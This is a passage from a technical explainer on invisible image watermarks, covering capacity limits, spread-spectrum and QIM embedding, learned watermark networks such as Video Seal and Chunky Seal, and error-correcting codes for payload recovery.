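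Seed-based marks suit the classical theory better because the generator's starting noise is Gaussian by design. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* models the damage as Gaussian noise in that starting noise, and its experiments support the approximation. *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (2026) derives a formula of Gel'fand and Pinsker's type for these marks, with the generator fixed. The marked output must follow exactly the same distribution as the generator's ordinary output, since there is no cover to stay close to, and the capacity depends on the length of the secret key.

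### Counting images

Petrov and colleagues calculate capacity by counting possible images instead of modelling a channel. Every message needs its own marked image, so an image can carry *b* bits only if it has at least 2<sup>*b*</sup> acceptable versions. With no limit on visible change, a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels could carry 1.57 million bits, its full uncompressed size.

A PSNR limit restricts the versions to a ball around the cover, in a space with one dimension for each of the 196,608 values. At 42 dB the radius is about 898 levels. The number of whole-number points in so large a ball is close to its volume, and the logarithm of the volume is approximately

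$$\frac{n}{2}\log_2(2\pi e \cdot \mathrm{MSE}).$$

This gives a little over 600,000 bits, or about three per value. Petrov and colleagues calculate 602,353. Raising the PSNR by 6 dB reduces the capacity by one bit per value.

The figure applies to a uniform mid-grey cover, which leaves room to move every value up or down. In the worst case every value is at 0 or 255, so the embedder can move each one in only one direction, which reduces the capacity by at most one more bit per value. Petrov and colleagues also subtract 10,240 bits in case the decoder confuses a marked version of one picture with a marked version of another. They base this number on a neural compressor that can describe at most 2<sup>10,240</sup> different pictures.

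An edit reduces the count by merging images. If two marked versions become identical after a crop, they can no longer stand for different messages. Petrov and colleagues write each edit as a matrix followed by rounding to whole numbers. The matrix squeezes the ball in some directions, and squeezing by half merges pairs of neighbouring images. It flattens the ball in other directions, which merges all images that differ only in those directions. It stretches the ball in the rest, which creates no new messages.

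JPEG compression rounds the strength of each frequency in the picture to a multiple of a fixed step, so it doesn't fit this form. Petrov and colleagues built a substitute called LinJPEG, which deletes the highest frequencies and leaves the others unchanged.

There are two ways to estimate the capacity that remains after a distortion. The heuristic estimate multiplies the squeezing factors together, and it can be too high or too low. In a two-dimensional test, rotating a disc by 45 degrees left 84% of the points distinct when the formula predicted 100%, and another matrix left 60% when the formula predicted 50%. The conservative estimate finds an upper bound *K* on the number of images that could merge into one, then subtracts log<sub>2</sub> *K* from the original capacity. The result is a very loose lower bound, because the method encloses an awkward shape in a much larger box.

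| Grey image, 256 by 256 pixels | Bits | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 42 dB, no edits | 602,353 | Count of points in the ball |
| 40 dB, LinJPEG at quality 8 of 15 | More than 196,000 | Heuristic |
| 40 dB, crop to a quarter | About 98,000 | Heuristic |
| 42 dB, LinJPEG at quality 8 of 15 | 26,273 | Conservative lower bound |
| 42 dB, rotation by 30 degrees | 14,676 | Conservative lower bound |
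| 42 dB, harshest crop | 904 | Conservative lower bound |

The conservative figures come from images of 16 by 16 pixels, because larger ones would take too much computation. Petrov and colleagues multiplied the results by 256 to estimate the capacity of full-size images. This scaling is sound for LinJPEG, which processes a large image as separate blocks that fit exactly into 16-pixel squares. Cropping does not work block by block, so its figure of 904 bits is an extrapolation from about 3.5 bits in a tiny image, and nobody has proved that it is a lower bound at full size.

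### How far current systems are from the limit

Petrov and colleagues conclude that current models use only a small part of the available capacity. To check that the gap was not just a product of their theory, they made the task as easy as possible. They retrained Video Seal, a neural watermark from Meta whose published version carries 256 bits, to mark a single plain grey image. They trained it without any edits to the image and used squared error as the only measure of image quality.

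| Method on a grey image | Bits | PSNR | Bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal | 512 | 51.5 dB | 100% |
| Video Seal | 1,024 | 40.1 dB | 89.6% |
| Linear embedder and decoder | 2,048 | 40.4 dB | 100% |
| Video Seal on 64 small tiles | 32,768 | 41.7 dB | 100% |
| Handcrafted code | 456,509 | 42 dB | 100% |

The linear model uses one matrix to turn the message into a pattern and another to turn the image back into a message. It needed 50 rounds of training, compared with 600 for Video Seal. For the tiled version, the researchers trained Video Seal on tiles of 32 by 32 pixels, each of which again carried 512 bits, and put 64 of these tiles side by side. The handcrafted code needs no training. At 42 dB it can change each value by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 levels, so each value is a digit in base five and carries log<sub>2</sub> 5, or 2.32, bits.

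These results are good evidence that Video Seal's design wastes capacity. Storing bits in a blank, unedited image should have been easy, and much simpler methods did better. The researchers tried only a few training settings, so another might get Video Seal past 1,024 bits, but that would not explain a shortfall of several hundred times. They also trained a much larger version, Chunky Seal, whose 1,024 bits survive ordinary edits about as well as Video Seal's 256.

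The remaining capacity is much harder to calculate once a mark has to be robust. The handcrafted code fails if noise moves a value by one level, because that turns one digit into another. The count of 602,353 has the same weakness, since it treats two images as different messages even when they differ by one level in one place. By Costa's formula, noise as faint as the watermark would cut the figure to about 98,000 bits, and noise at 30 dB to 8,700.

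LinJPEG also leaves out this kind of damage. Petrov and colleagues' example rounding table for real JPEG has steps between 10 and 121. A 42 dB mark spread evenly over the frequencies changes each coefficient by about two, so most of the rounded values would stay the same. An embedder can instead make larger changes to fewer frequencies, but the 26,273 bits are still a lower bound for LinJPEG, not for JPEG.

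Each bound also covers only one known edit. If the edit is unknown but is one of *T* possibilities, a marked image can clash with at most *T*<sup>2</sup>*K* others, where *K* is now the largest merged group under any of the edits. In theory, a list of a thousand possible edits reduces capacity by only about 20 bits compared with the worst single edit on the list, although such a code might be impossible to decode in practice. Several edits in a row are a bigger problem, because each one merges more images. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not cover combinations of edits, or any measure of visibility other than PSNR.

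They also do not cover an attacker who adapts to the mark. The game covers such an attacker, but only within a limit on squared error that a crop can easily exceed. So there is no calculated capacity for an image that someone crops and then deliberately attacks, or for one that another model regenerates.

Other work still supports the broad conclusion. Moulin and O'Sullivan found in 2003 that many information-hiding systems operated far below capacity. By the noise calculation, a 256-bit payload uses about 3% of what the example image could carry at 30 dB, and a 1,024-bit payload uses about 12%. Some of the remaining capacity is lost in making the watermark survive crops and rotations, but no existing calculation determines how much.

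In the block design that Bistroń and Piotrowski tested, the limits depended on the type of distortion rather than on payload size itself. Crops and weakened marks caused problems, and compression caused errors that training did not remove. All three problems arise before decoding, so training the decoder for longer does not solve them. They kept the embedder fixed, so their tests do not show how much a better embedder could recover.

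Petrov and colleagues propose that designers first test new methods on a grey image. When the image is not edited, the number of bits should grow in proportion to the number of pixels and at least match what the linear and handcrafted methods achieve. Cropping the image to a quarter of its area should also cut the number of bits to a quarter. Video Seal fails the test of scaling with image size because it carries 512 bits both in an image of 32 by 32 pixels and in one with 64 times the area.

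## Spreading the bits over the image and reading them by correlation

ADD, the method that marked Bob's picture, writes each bit as a faint pattern and reads it back by multiplying and adding. Such marks are called spread-spectrum watermarks, named after a radio technique that spreads a narrow signal over a wide band so that little of it sits at any one frequency. They carry far fewer bits than the theoretical capacity, but a designer can estimate their error rates before marking any images.

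### One pattern in the strongest frequencies

Cox, Kilian and colleagues proposed the best-known early version in *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia* (1997). Their method hides a single pattern and detects whether it is present.

1. The embedder applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes the cover as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a coefficient that gives its strength.
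2. It picks the largest coefficients, leaving out the one for average brightness.
3. It draws a random number *w* for each chosen coefficient, typically 1,000 in all, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The owner keeps these numbers secret, or regenerates them from a key.
4. It changes each coefficient *x* to *x*(1 + α*w*), where α is small, and transforms the result back into an image.
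5. The detector subtracts the original image's coefficients from those of the suspect copy, which gives an estimate *w*\* of each hidden number. It then calculates the score

$$\mathrm{sim} = \frac{\sum w_i w_i^*}{\sqrt{\sum (w_i^*)^2}}.$$

The large coefficients are mostly low frequencies, which carry the broad shapes of the picture. Compression discards mainly high frequencies, so it would erase a mark placed there with little visible change to the picture. An attacker who damages the large coefficients enough to erase the mark also spoils the picture.

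If the suspect image is unrelated to the pattern, the score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A score above 5 then has a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. A provider that compares the image with many stored patterns needs a higher threshold.

A patent on the scheme, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, describes the robustness tests. The detector's score stayed well above chance after the researchers shrank the image to half its width and height and enlarged it again. The mark also survived JPEG compression at 5% quality, and a round of printing, photocopying and scanning. The researchers also put five marks into one image, one after another, and compared the result with 1,000 random patterns. The five correct patterns stood out clearly. They also stood out when the researchers averaged five copies that each carried a different mark,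 as a group of buyers might do to hide who leaked a film.

In all these tests the detector had the original image. When the researchers cropped a picture to its central quarter, they filled in the missing three quarters from the unmarked original before running the detector. The tests are good evidence that a pattern in strong frequencies survives heavy damage. They are much weaker evidence that a verifier who finds a picture online and has no original could detect the pattern, because the cover image interferes with the mark most in the large coefficients.

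### One signed pattern for each bit

Mayer, in *Optimization of Multibit Watermarking*, describes the usual way to send a longer message, which is to give each bit its own pattern and add or subtract that pattern as in ADD. The work of decoding then grows in proportion to the number of bits. If every possible message had its own pattern instead, a 128-bit identifier would need 2<sup>128</sup> patterns, and the decoder would have to try them all.

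The patterns can occupy separate pixels or overlap across the whole image. Overlapping patterns interfere unless they are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two of them pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero. Random patterns are only roughly orthogonal, and short ones can be badly correlated, so designers often adjust them to remove the correlation.

The error rate depends on how large the signal is relative to the noise. Suppose the image has *N* pixel values and *K* embedded bits, and each pattern consists of +1s and −1s.

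- If the total mark has mean square *D*<sub>1</sub>, each pattern has strength √(*D*<sub>1</sub>/*K*).
- When the decoder multiplies the image by one pattern and adds up, that pattern contributes *N*√(*D*<sub>1</sub>/*K*) to the total, with a plus or minus sign for the bit.
- The decoder first filters out the smooth, predictable part of the picture. The cover that remains has variance *S* and the attack noise has variance *D*<sub>2</sub>. Over *N* independent values, they add a random error with standard deviation √(*N*(*S* + *D*<sub>2</sub>)).
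- The decoder gets the bit wrong if this random error is larger than the signal and has the opposite sign.

Dividing the signal by the standard deviation gives

$$P(\text{bit error}) = Q\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{N D_1}{K(S + D_2)}}\right),$$

where *Q*(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than *x* standard deviations above the mean. The formula assumes that the patterns are orthogonal and that the filter leaves them intact.

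The small colour image from the capacity calculation has *N* = 196,608, a mark at 42 dB (*D*<sub>1</sub> = 4.1) and noise at 30 dB (*D*<sub>2</sub> = 65). Suppose the filter leaves a residual cover variance of *S* = 100.

| Embedded bits | Bit error rate | Bit error rate if the decoder has the cover |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>−29</sup> |
| 256 | 6 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
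| 1,000 | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 4,000 | 13% | 3.9% |

With 256 bits, only about one image in 600 would contain any errors. With 1,000 bits, each pattern changes a pixel value by only 0.06 of a level, so almost every image would contain several errors.

These rates depend heavily on the filter. If the decoder worked on the unfiltered picture, which has a variance of 2,500, the error rate would be 3.8% with 100 bits and 29% with 1,000.

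Giving each bit its own block of pixels would produce the same error rates against even noise, because each bit's pattern would be stronger but cover fewer pixels. Overlapping patterns do better when the damage is uneven. Suppose a crop removes half the image and the decoder can still align the rest with the patterns. With 1,000 overlapping patterns, every bit loses half its signal energy and half its noise, and the error rate rises from 1.4% to 5.9%. With separate blocks, half the bits are lost and the decoder has to guess them, so the overall error rate is about 26%.

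The decoder still has to know where the remaining half belongs. If the pattern changes at random from one pixel to the next, a one-pixel shift leaves it uncorrelated with the decoder's copy and raises the error rate to 50%. Cox and colleagues' scheme could use the original to realign a distorted copy. A decoder without the original needs another way to find the position, such as a second mark that serves as a reference grid.

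### The cost of treating the cover as noise

In the error formula, *S* does the same harm as *D*<sub>2</sub>, although the embedder knows the cover exactly. Even with no attack noise, the decoder would misread 8% of 4,000 bits in the untouched image. Putting *S* into the Gaussian capacity formula gives

$$196{,}608 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{4.1}{100 + 65}\right) \approx 3{,}500\ \text{bits},$$

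compared with the 8,700 that Costa's result allows for the same mark and noise. The scheme therefore gives up 60% of the capacity before the designer has chosen an error-correcting code.

A decoder that keeps only the sign of each total loses more. At an error rate of 13%, 4,000 embedded bits can carry at most about 1,700 bits of payload. Longer codewords would raise this limit, but only to about 2,200. A decoder can recover the rest by passing the size of each total to the error-correcting code, so that totals close to zero count for less.

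### False alarms and the Gaussian tail

The same reasoning gives the false-alarm rate for detecting one known pattern. In an unmarked image, the total has mean zero and standard deviation √(*N*(*S* + *D*<sub>2</sub>)). A detector that raises an alarm when the total exceeds *t* standard deviations has a false-alarm rate of *Q*(*t*). A rate of one in a million requires *t* = 4.75.

Detecting a mark takes far less energy than reading a message. If a designer reserved 2% of the example's permitted change for a detection pattern, marked images would score 9.9 standard deviations on average. At a threshold of 4.75, the detector would miss about one marked image in seven million.

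The calculation treats the total as Gaussian because it is a sum of many small terms. This is safe near the middle of the curve, where bit errors of a few per cent arise, but much less safe in the far tail. The standard bound on the approximation's error, the Berry–Esseen theorem, is no better than about 0.001 for 196,608 independent terms. If the formula gave a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the true rate could be one in 2,000 and still be consistent with that bound.

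Differences between images can do this. Suppose that 90% of unmarked images are smooth, with a residual variance of 50, and the other 10% are heavily textured, with a variance of 550. The average is still 100. A designer who sets the threshold from this average expects one false alarm per million images. But for the textured images, the threshold is only 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, and 0.7% of them trigger a false alarm. Over the whole collection, the false-alarm rate is about 700 times what the designer intended.

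Reliability also depends significantly on spatial correlation in the watermark, according to *Modelling the False Alarm and Missed Detection Rate for Electronic Watermarks* (1998). Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so if the pattern keeps the same sign over small patches, the errors from those pixels add up instead of cancelling. In the extreme case, where the four values in each patch vary together exactly, the example image behaves as if it had a quarter as many values, and the error rate for 1,000 bits rises to 13%.

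Frequency coefficients of natural images are not Gaussian either. Most are close to zero, but a few are very large and can dominate the correlation sum. Mayer notes that plain correlation is the optimal detector only for Gaussian signals. A better detector gives large coefficients less weight. If the residual followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, keeping only the sign of each value would help detection of a weak mark as much as halving the noise variance. Such detectors need an accurate model of the cover, and an error in the model changes the false-alarm rate.

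Normalising the correlation by the overall strength of the image, as Cox and colleagues' score does, corrects for pictures that are more textured than average. It also changes the distribution, because a fully normalised correlation cannot exceed 1, whereas a bell curve has no upper limit. With a pattern of 100 values and a threshold of 0.5, the Gaussian formula gives a false-alarm rate of 2.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. For random patterns with no preferred direction, the exact rate is 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. A designer who relied on the Gaussian formula would therefore set the threshold too high and miss marks unnecessarily. With hundreds of thousands of values, the discrepancy is negligible.

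If a random key makes the signs in the pattern independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a normalised score above *t* to *e*<sup>−*t*²/2</sup> for any unmarked image. Raising the threshold from 4.75 to 5.26 is then enough to guarantee that this chance is at most one in a million.

But the guarantee holds over many possible keys, and a provider may use one key for millions of pictures. Zhong (2006), in *Watermark Embedding and Detection*, criticises earlier analyses for deriving the detector on the assumption that the watermark is fixed, then treating it as random when they calculate performance. With a fixed key, similar pictures get similar scores, so a false alarm on one photograph may come with false alarms on every other shot of the same scene.

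For this reason the designer has to run the detector, with its actual key, on real unmarked images. If 10,000 independent images produce no false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million independent images without a false alarm.

### Cancelling the cover

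The even-and-odd scheme from the discussion of capacity avoids interference from the cover. *Quantization Index Modulation* (Chen and Wornell, 2001) generalised it into the method of the same name (QIM). The embedder has one set of allowed values for a zero and another for a one, and it moves the cover to the nearest value in the set for the bit being embedded.

With a spacing of 16, pixel values of 128, 144, 160 and so on encode a zero, and the values halfway between, such as 136, 152 and 168, encode a one. A pixel of 137 moves to 144 for a zero or to 136 for a one. The decoder finds the nearest of these values, so it reads the bit correctly as long as noise shifts the pixel by less than 4 levels. A wider spacing tolerates more noise but changes the picture more, since the mean squared change is the square of the spacing divided by 12.

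At 42 dB the spacing would be only 7 levels, far too narrow when noise typically moves each value by 8. Chen and Wornell therefore combine QIM with spreading. The embedder calculates the cover's correlation with a bit's pattern, then adds or subtracts just enough of the pattern to bring the total to an allowed value. This concentrates the change permitted across many pixels in a single number. When the cover is 30 dB stronger than the noise, they calculate that this method outperforms ordinary spread spectrum by 28.8 dB, a factor of about 750 in signal-to-noise ratio. In the running example, the filter has already removed most of the cover, so the factor is only about 1.9.

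A refinement called distortion compensation uses a wider spacing but moves the total only part of the way to the allowed value. The remaining gap acts as extra noise, but the wider spacing more than makes up for it. Chen and Wornell prove that this version, with suitable coding, reaches the full capacity for Gaussian noise.

Malvar and Florencio (2003), in *Improved Spread Spectrum*, stay closer to the original scheme. Their embedder measures how much the cover raises or lowers the correlation total, subtracts some or all of that effect, and then adds the signed pattern as usual. They report gains of 20 dB over ordinary spread spectrum in some examples, and roughly the same resistance to noise as QIM.

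The table shows these methods applied to the running example. For QIM, the key is assumed to shift the allowed values by a random amount, so the size of the change doesn't depend on the cover.

| Method | Error rate, 1,000 bits | Error rate, 4,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Spread spectrum | 1.4% | 13% |
| QIM | 0.23% | 13% |
| QIM with distortion compensation | 0.15% | 8% |
| Improved spread spectrum | 0.05% | 8% |
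| Decoder has the cover | 0.02% | 3.9% |

Plain QIM brings no benefit at 4,000 bits because noise in either direction can push a total too far from its allowed value. With spread spectrum, only noise in one direction causes an error.

Malvar and Florencio point out that QIM is also sensitive to changes of scale. Suppose the embedder writes a zero by setting a pixel to 208, and someone then brightens the picture by multiplying every value by 1.03. The pixel becomes 214, which is closer to 216, the value that encodes a one, so the decoder reads the wrong bit. The edit is barely visible, but the decoder's allowed values do not scale with the picture. A correlation decoder is unaffected, because multiplying a total by 1.03 does not change its sign.

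How much a brightness change matters depends on how far apart the allowed values are relative to the size of the totals. With 1,000 spread bits, in the units where the noise has a standard deviation of 8, the allowed values are 98 apart and the raw cover contributes about 50 to a typical total. Brightening by 3% shifts that total by about 1.5, well within the tolerance of 25. The same 3% would cause a far bigger shift in the large, low-frequency coefficients that Cox and colleagues chose. Scagliola's *Digital watermarking methods applied to non additive channels* covers one countermeasure, angular QIM, which quantizes the angle between groups of values. Rescaling all the values by the same factor leaves that angle unchanged.

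Cancelling the cover also makes it harder to hide the mark well. Designers prefer to embed more strongly in busy texture and more weakly in smooth sky, but Zhong observes that this is difficult when the pattern's strength already depends on the cover's total. For marks without a payload, Zhong proposes adding the pattern with the same sign as the cover's total, so that the two reinforce each other. The detector then checks for a total that is large in either direction. This lets the embedder vary the strength with the texture, but the sign can no longer carry a bit.

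### What learned decoders keep and what they drop

Neural networks now usually embed and read the bits. Most post-hoc methods have followed a design called HiDDeN, which trains an embedding network and a decoding network together, with simulated distortions between them. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev et al., 2026), a benchmark of 32 invisible watermarks and 34 ways of erasing them, still includes a classical spread-spectrum method.

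Learned watermarks work on the same basic principle. The embedder usually makes a faint change that depends on the message and spreads each bit over many pixels, and the decoder combines the evidence into one score per bit, whose sign gives the bit's value. Training replaces the hand-built parts. The decoder can learn its own filter for suppressing the cover, and the embedder takes the cover as input, so it can learn to cancel some of the interference. Both can also learn to handle crops and compression, which the error formula leaves out.

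The tradeoff is that the designer can no longer calculate the error rates from the formula and has to measure them, because nothing in a trained network supplies *S* or shows that the scores have Gaussian tails.

Learned embedders also usually lack a secret key. In a spread-spectrum scheme, the provider can publish the whole algorithm and keep only the key private. A typical learned embedder takes only an image and a message as input, so anyone who obtains it can write any message, and anyone who obtains the decoder can read every mark. If a spread-spectrum key leaks, the provider can immediately draw new patterns for future images, whereas replacing a leaked network requires training another.

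A key also makes the false-alarm rate predictable. When the patterns have independent random signs, each bit read from an unmarked image is equally likely to be 0 or 1 over the choice of key, and the bits are independent. Abud and colleagues assume this for every multi-bit method when they calculate detection thresholds. The assumption need not hold for a network with fixed weights, and it does not hold for the bits from Sander and colleagues' decoder.

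Encrypting or signing the payload restores part of the protection the key provided. An outsider with the embedder can no longer create a valid message, but can still copy an existing one onto another image or overwrite it.

A short key can be found by trying every possible value. Mayer's example of a pattern generator has about two billion starting values, and anyone who knew the algorithm and had one marked image could try them all on a graphics card. In the 100-bit example, the right pattern would typically score 7 standard deviations, which is probably higher than any of the two billion wrong ones would score. A 128-bit key has too many possible values to search this way.

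## Measuring errors after ordinary editing and correcting them

The error rates measured for a learned watermark depend heavily on which edits its training included.

### Training with simulated edits

Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, introduced the usual way of training the embedder and decoder together. Each round has five steps:

1. The embedder writes a random message into a cover image.
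2. A distortion step damages the marked image, for example by cropping, blurring or compressing it.
3. The decoder tries to read the message from the damaged copy.
4. The training program calculates a loss, a number that rises with errors in the message and with the change to the picture.
5. The program works out how a small change to each weight in the two networks would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

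To adjust the embedder, the program has to trace the effect of each weight through the distortion step, which is how the embedder learns to put bits where the edit won't destroy them. JPEG makes this difficult because it rounds the strength of each frequency. A tiny change before rounding usually makes no difference afterwards, so the program can't calculate which way to adjust the weights.

Zhu and colleagues trained networks on two imitations of JPEG that avoid rounding. One keeps only the lowest frequencies. The other deletes frequencies at random, but is more likely to delete those that JPEG rounds coarsely. Networks trained on either imitation could also read marks after real JPEG compression.

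In *Video Seal*, Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues (2024) apply real compression during training, but adjust the embedder as if compression had left the image unchanged. After training the embedder and decoder together, they freeze the embedder and continue training the decoder, which improves accuracy without making the mark more visible.

The first version of Video Seal, which embeds 96 bits, was much less accurate when edits were stronger than those used in its training. The training included rotations of up to 10 degrees and crops that kept at least 70% of each side. Petrov and colleagues measured a bit accuracy of 90% after a rotation of 10 degrees and 55%, little better than guessing, after one of 30 degrees. Bit accuracy was 87% after a crop to 71% of each side and 64% after a crop to 55%.

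### From bit accuracy to usable bits

Bit accuracy alone doesn't show how large a payload a watermark can deliver. The capacity calculation showed that each embedded bit can carry at most 1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>(*p*) payload bits, where *p* is the bit error rate and *h*<sub>2</sub>, the binary entropy function, measures the uncertainty about whether a given bit is wrong. Multiplying this limit by the number of embedded bits gives the ideal payload, the most that an ideal code could recover if errors are independent. Fernandez and colleagues point out that 128 bits read with 90% accuracy can carry more (68 bits) than 64 bits read with 99% accuracy (58.8 bits).

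The same formula gives the shortest possible codeword for a given payload. A 128-bit identifier needs at least 147 embedded bits at an error rate of 1.75%, and 241 at 10%.

The table compares Chunky Seal with the 256-bit Video Seal on photographs. Petrov and colleagues made Chunky Seal by enlarging Video Seal. The last four rows are calculated from the measured accuracy, assuming independent errors.

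| | Chunky Seal | Video Seal |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded bits | 1,024 | 256 |
| Weights in the embedder | 1,023 million | 11 million |
| Weights in the decoder | 774 million | 33 million |
| PSNR | 45.3 dB | 44.4 dB |
| Bit accuracy after a crop | 98.25% | 98.04% |
| Bit accuracy after JPEG | 98.79% | 99.74% |
| All bits correct after a crop | 1 image in 70 million | 0.6% of images |
| All bits correct after JPEG | 1 image in 260,000 | 51% of images |
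| Ideal payload after a crop | 890 bits | 220 bits |
| Ideal payload after JPEG | 930 bits | 250 bits |

An accuracy of 98.25% means about 18 errors in 1,024 bits, so a message without error correction would almost never arrive intact. Even on unedited images, Chunky Seal reads 99.74% of its bits correctly, which would leave all 1,024 correct in only about 7% of images.

With ideal error correction, Chunky Seal could still carry about four times as many bits as Video Seal after a crop, and its advantage is larger for harsh crops. When a crop keeps 63% of each side, Chunky Seal reads 93% of its bits correctly and Video Seal 67%, which reduces their ideal payloads to about 670 and 21 bits, respectively.

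Petrov and colleagues describe the two models as comparably robust, which is fair for mild crops but not for JPEG compression, after which Chunky Seal makes nearly five times as many errors as Video Seal. Chunky Seal also takes 0.27 seconds to mark an image, compared with 0.06 for Video Seal.

### Why the average image is the wrong guide

An 890-bit payload, with the other 134 bits used for redundancy, would fail on many images even with an ideal code.

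The 98.25% accuracy is an average over four crops, listed as keeping 77%, 84%, 89% and 95% of the image. These percentages are probably side lengths, since they are the square roots of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, although Bistroń and Piotrowski read them as areas. For the tightest crop, the accuracy is 97.13% and the ideal payload is about 830 bits, so the 890-bit payload is too long for a typical image cropped this much.

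Accuracy also varies between images. Petrov and colleagues report a spread of 1.75 percentage points around the average of 98.25%. If every image had the same error rate, chance would produce a spread of only about 0.4 points. Mixing four crops may explain part of the difference, but some images are probably much harder to read than others. At 1.75 points below the average, accuracy is 96.5% and the ideal payload is 800 bits. At 3.5 points below, the ideal payload is 720 bits.

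The decoder has to recover each message from a single image, so unused redundancy in an easy image can't help a hard one. The designer has to size the code for the worst images the service is meant to handle.

*TrustMark* (2023) reports that its 100-bit neural watermark gives its worst results on highly cluttered images, perhaps because the mark interferes with fine detail.

### Repetition, BCH and polar codes

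The simplest code for a 64-bit payload embeds each bit three times and takes a majority vote. The copies should be far apart in the image, because a local edit could otherwise destroy all three.

BCH (Bose-Chaudhuri-Hocquenghem) codes add redundant bits chosen so that any two valid codewords differ in many positions. The version listed in *UniMark* (2026), a watermark for another type of image generator, encodes 64 bits as 127. Its codewords differ in at least 21 positions, so the decoder can correct up to ten errors.

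Polar codes mix the input bits so that some input positions become very reliable and the others almost useless. The encoder puts the payload in the reliable positions and sets the rest to fixed values that the decoder knows. In *NAWE*, Chaban, Kinakh and colleagues (2026) add a 16-bit checksum to the payload before encoding it. Their decoder keeps a list of the most plausible messages and returns one whose checksum matches.

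| Code | Embedded bits | Rate (payload ÷ embedded bits) | Errors corrected | Message recovered at 1.75% errors | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 1 | None | 32% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Threefold repetition | 192 | 0.33 | One in each group of three | 94% | 63% | 16% |
| BCH | 127 | 0.50 | Any ten | Over 99.9% | 95% | 27% |
| Polar with checksum | 128 | 0.50 | No fixed number | Depends on the decoder | Depends on the decoder | Depends on the decoder |

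The percentages again assume independent errors. Repetition uses the most bits and still recovers fewer messages than BCH. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* calls repetition highly suboptimal and recommends codes such as polar codes for rates close to capacity. These codes come closest to capacity when the codeword is long.

The BCH code works well at a 5% bit error rate but fails on most images at 10%. Because the drop is so abrupt, variation between images is damaging, as in Xu and colleagues' results on compressed images. Their decoder read 97.7% of 256 bits correctly, or about six errors per image, and a BCH code of that length with a 128-bit payload can correct about 18. If errors were independent and equally common in every image, fewer than one image in 1,000 would exceed this limit. But Xu and colleagues failed to recover the identifier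 from 7.3% of images, so the errors must have been concentrated in images that were hard to decode.

A decoder can correct more errors if it has information about which bits are doubtful. *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026) describes a watermark protected by a BCH code that corrects up to five errors. Under the most damaging attack in its tests, the code recovered 81.8% of messages. When the decoder also tried flipping the least certain bits before correction, it recovered 91.7%, including messages with six to twelve errors.

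A decoder can also recover more data if it knows which bits are missing. Suppose an edit blanks out a fifth of an image with 1,024 embedded bits. If the decoder guesses the missing bits, it gets half of them wrong, for an error rate of 10%, which leaves an ideal payload of about 540 bits. If it can recognise the blank area and mark those bits as missing, the ideal payload is about 820 bits.

With enough redundancy, a message can survive a bit error rate close to the 50% expected from random guessing. *Reject and Report* (2026) encodes 152 bits (a 128-bit message and a 24-bit checksum) in a 16,384-bit codeword. An ideal code with that much redundancy could tolerate an error rate of about 44%.

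### When there are too many errors

The codes behave differently once the errors exceed what they can correct, which matters when the message names a source.

A majority vote always produces an answer and gives no warning when that answer is wrong. With each bit repeated three times and a bit error rate of 5%, the decoder returns a wrong message for 37% of images.

A BCH decoder usually finds no valid codeword close enough to the damaged string and reports a failure. But if the string is within range of a codeword for another message, the decoder returns that message as if it were correct. In the 127-bit example, about one random string in 40,000 is within range of a valid codeword.

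A decoder is much more likely to accept a random string as a valid codeword when the code has fewer redundant bits. One version of TrustMark's code protects 61 payload bits with 35 redundant bits and corrects up to five errors. It would accept about 0.19% of random strings. A code of the same 96-bit length with only 21 redundant bits, correcting up to three errors, would accept about 7%. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark, ran the decoders of four TrustMark variants on unmarked images, four times on each. The decoders reported a valid codeword at least once for between 5.9% and 15.3% of the images. Successful error correction is therefore poor evidence that an image contains a watermark.

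Without a checksum, a polar decoder also always returns a message. A 16-bit checksum accepts a wrong message with probability one in 65,536, but the decoder may test many candidates. If it tests 100, the chance that at least one wrong message passes is about one in 650. A 24-bit checksum, as in *Reject and Report*, reduces this to about one in 170,000. The extra eight bits take up a little space in the codeword but help prevent the decoder from naming the wrong source.

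### Where more training does not help

Bistroń and Piotrowski subjected images marked with their block design to 31 edits and recorded how much each edit changed the picture. The change in the picture turned out to be almost useless for predicting the damage to the message, with a rank correlation of −0.06. Four edits to the 64-bit version show why:

| Edit | PSNR of the edited image | Bit error rate |
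|---|---|---|
| Halving the brightness | 12.2 dB | 0.0001 |
| Cropping to half the area | 12.2 dB | 0.49 |
| Blanking out a fifth of the image | 18.7 dB | 0.09 |
| Rescaling by 0.7 | 29.4 dB | 0.47 |

Halving the brightness changes every pixel but leaves each block where the decoder expects it, whereas the crop moves the blocks. Block size affects the error rate after rotation as much as it does after the milder crop described earlier. After a 10-degree rotation, the error rate was 0.22 with 64 bits, 0.44 with 256, 0.49 with 1,024 and 0.50 with 16,384.

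Training the decoder on rotated images hardly helped. For a 5-degree rotation, well inside the training range, the error rate fell only from 0.021 to 0.018. A blur also caused severe errors, at a rate of 0.49, even though it didn't misalign the image.

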